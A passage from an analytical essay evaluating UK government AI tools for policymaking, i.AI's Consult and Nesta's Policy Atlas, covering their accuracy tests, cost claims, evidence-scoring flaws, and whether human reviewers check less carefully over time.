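Even that test could not show how often Consult is right. i.AI acknowledges in a footnote that nothing makes a reviewer's choice the correct one. If someone writes "I would lose my car and couldn't get to work", one careful reader might choose a theme about transport and another a theme about employment. Unlike a hurricane's position, which analysts can establish afterwards, the theme of this sentence is a matter of judgement. An F1 score of 0.816 does not mean that Consult was wrong about 18 per cent of the time, and no tool could score 1 against both of two reviewers who disagree.

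Officials still need to know whether disagreements come from random or systematic errors. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers mention cost. Individual reviewers miss some of these and wrongly add others, so their totals may still be close to 300. A tool that always misses indirect mentions might find 240 every time. It could agree with individual reviewers as often as they agree with each other and still undercount.

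Consult may have a mild fault of this kind, since reviewers in the second phase added 19,047 themes and removed only 6,498. This had little effect on the ranking. The 140 common themes moved by half a place on average, and only four moved more than two places. Consult also scored about the same on answers from disabled and non-disabled people, an important check for a consultation about disability benefits.

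The ranking is good evidence that officials would have seen the same main themes with or without the reviewers' changes. But i.AI left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of answers, and rare points can matter in a consultation. People choose whether to respond, so the frequency of a theme doesn't reliably measure public opinion, and one lawyer who spots a loophole may be more useful than a thousand people who repeat a familiar complaint. Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of answers, about 3,200, as making a point that no theme covered. i.AI reasonably took the low figure to mean that the list had no major gaps, but officials looking for points like the lawyer's should start with those answers.

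Counting themes also gives campaigners a reason to write responses that inflate the count for their own arguments. Officials at a round table held by the Institute for Government, a think tank, raised the risk that respondents would game such tools. A campaign could now use a language model to reword the same argument thousands of times, very cheaply, and submit every version.

### What Consult saves and what officials still check

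An archived i.AI page, *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, reports that the government spends about £20 million a year analysing consultations, and that Consult was 400 times cheaper than existing methods in initial testing. The benefits evaluation found that reviewers took a median of 19 seconds to check an answer, but it did not time people sorting the same answers by hand, so it cannot confirm the size of the reported saving.

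At that pace, checking 100,000 answers would take about 530 hours, so most of the promised saving depends on people checking only some of them. In the benefits consultation, officials approved the themes and reviewers checked a large sample while the consultation was open. After it closed, they checked another 200 answers to each question, because later responses might have raised different points. i.AI judged that the results supported using Consult on the full set.

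This is a sensible way to decide how far to trust the tool, because the sample came from the consultation in question. It fits the handbook's advice that new methods need more checking and that confidence should grow with repeated tests. The weakness is that i.AI both built and evaluated Consult, although Consult's code is public and i.AI published the less favourable campaign results.

### Policy Atlas

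Policy Atlas is meant for an earlier stage, when officials are still looking for ideas. Nesta, a British research and innovation foundation, built it to find and summarise evidence on what has been tried elsewhere. An official describes a problem, and the program searches one database of more than 400 million academic works and another of more than 20 million policy documents. Language models then pick out the relevant sources, extract the policies and their results, and rate the strength of the evidence. According to Nesta's *Putting evidence at the centre of policymaking*, about 100 people in government departments had tried the tool and run more than 1,000 searches by September 2026.

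The accounts of these pilots come from Nesta, which also chose the users it quotes. In *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026), the developers describe interviews and demonstrations with current and former officials, economists and advisers in the summer of 2025. Pilots on live policy questions followed, with 40 people at the Department of Health and Social Care and 10 at the Cabinet Office. The developers drew on usage data, online discussions and short interviews, and had no comparison group working without the tool.

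Users were most doubtful about the ratings. In the early version, described in Nesta's *Using AI to generate policy blueprints*, a language model scored each policy from one to five for strength of evidence and for predicted impact. The impact scale was flawed because a five meant "strong causal evidence", so a policy with a tiny but well-proven effect could apparently have earned the top impact score.

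The Policy Atlas team's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that a model's five-star ratings of evidence were inconsistent and that users could not tell how it had reached them. The developers replaced this approach. A language model now places each document in a category, such as systematic review or expert opinion, and fixed rules then turn the category into a score, with a deduction for small samples in studies of cause and effect. Users can see the category and the model's reason for choosing it.

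The categories are an improvement on star ratings because an official can open a document and quickly see whether it is a systematic review, but could not check a rating of three stars out of five in the same way. However, the model assigns the category from the title and abstract alone, so a badly run trial can score as highly as a good one if it is large enough. Users could also take strong evidence to mean that a policy works, when a large review may have found that it has no effect. The developers tested the categories on 90 documents that people had labelled and chose the most accurate model, but did not report how accurate it was.

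Officials can check the studies that Policy Atlas finds, but its output doesn't show which relevant studies it missed. Nesta has been looking for such gaps by repeating some of its own systematic reviews with the tool and comparing the results. Nesta's September 2026 overview doesn't include findings from this work, which would be better evidence of how well the tool works than user satisfaction. Nesta acknowledges that the field has no shared standards for evaluating such tools.

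A research officer at the health department said Policy Atlas had saved a lot of time, but that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. This is encouraging because the officer was still exercising judgement. It also suggests that Nesta exaggerates when it advertises "weeks' worth of analysis" in minutes.

Advisers at the centre of government may be less careful. One former adviser to the prime minister wanted to see the balance of evidence before asking a department for work or writing the prime minister a note. The developers concluded that such users need material that can go straight into a briefing. These advisers have the least time to check a summary, and a mistake in one could reach the prime minister without an assurer seeing it.

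### Laura Gilbert's case for new tools

Laura Gilbert, who worked on data science in 10 Downing Street and now leads AI work at the Tony Blair Institute, thinks critics should compare new tools with how governments make policy today. In *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026), she says she has more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" devise a policy overnight to be announced the next morning.

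Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014 without a pilot. The ministry paid private companies according to how many offenders committed new crimes. The reoffending figures took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute them to a particular company. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Gilbert says such failures happen because nobody asks the questions that would expose the flaws.

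Gilbert also doubts that experts' confidence is a good guide to their accuracy. Pignataro (2026), in *Predicting the Future?*, reports a talk in which Gilbert described policy experts dismissing her data models and cited Philip Tetlock's study of 284 experts to show that experts can be confident without being accurate.

Gilbert is right that an imperfect tool may still be better than four tired people. Her probation example supports the case for AI less well because, by her own account, probation staff had objected and the ministry went ahead anyway. The ministry might also have ignored a tool that raised the same objection. Such a tool could still help where junior officials see a flaw but are afraid to mention it, provided it does not simply agree with the minister.

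Critics argue that government already fails to use much of what it knows. JRF's *Harder, better, faster, stronger?* contrasts the excitement about AI with a parliamentary committee's finding that existing government data are going to waste in silos. A faster search tool would not fix that. The government's own experience of adopting AI has been mixed. *What we learned from the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars programme* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that moving beyond pilots was slow, that teams struggled to show the value of their projects early on, and that departments often duplicated one another's work.

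Better software may not settle which AI method officials should use. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes how Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of Cambridge University tested four ways of using AI on the same 63 United Nations documents. The options open to officials range from pasting a document into a chat window to running a whole archive through a commercial model. They found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods. Someone has to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight, and that choice affects the evidence a minister sees. Under the AQuA Book, the analyst would have to record the reasons for the choice, but an official working alone in a chat window may not notice that she has made one.

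### Whether checking declines

None of the published Consult or Policy Atlas trials measured whether people check less as a tool becomes familiar, but there are good reasons to expect that they do. Reviewers in the benefits consultation changed about one answer in four, which regularly reminded them that Consult could be wrong. If a later version needed a change only once in 1,000 answers, a reviewer working at the median pace would go more than five hours between changes.

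The median checking time was 23 seconds in the Scottish evaluation, according to Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation*, and 19 seconds in the later one. The reviewers, topics and answers all differed, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. Within the benefits consultation, reviewers spent longer on longer answers, which suggests they were reading them. But i.AI reported only totals for the whole exercise.

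Consult recorded when each reviewer first saw each answer, and reviewers made an average of about 840 checks each. i.AI could compare each reviewer's first hundred checks with their last hundred to see whether they changed fewer of Consult's choices over time. A fall would be ambiguous, since reviewers might have grown careless or might have learned which choices to leave alone. Nesta could publish how often users open the cited documents in their first week and in their fifth.

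A department could test whether its reviewers become less careful over time by repeatedly planting errors, as suggested earlier for overseers under Article 14. Britain's energy department already trains staff to check models by giving them a deliberately sabotaged one. A department that routinely uses Consult could add 20 plainly wrong themes to a batch of answers every month, and correct any that its reviewers miss before anyone uses the results. If the reviewers caught 18 in the first month and 9 a year later, the department would know that they were checking less carefully, even if Consult had improved.
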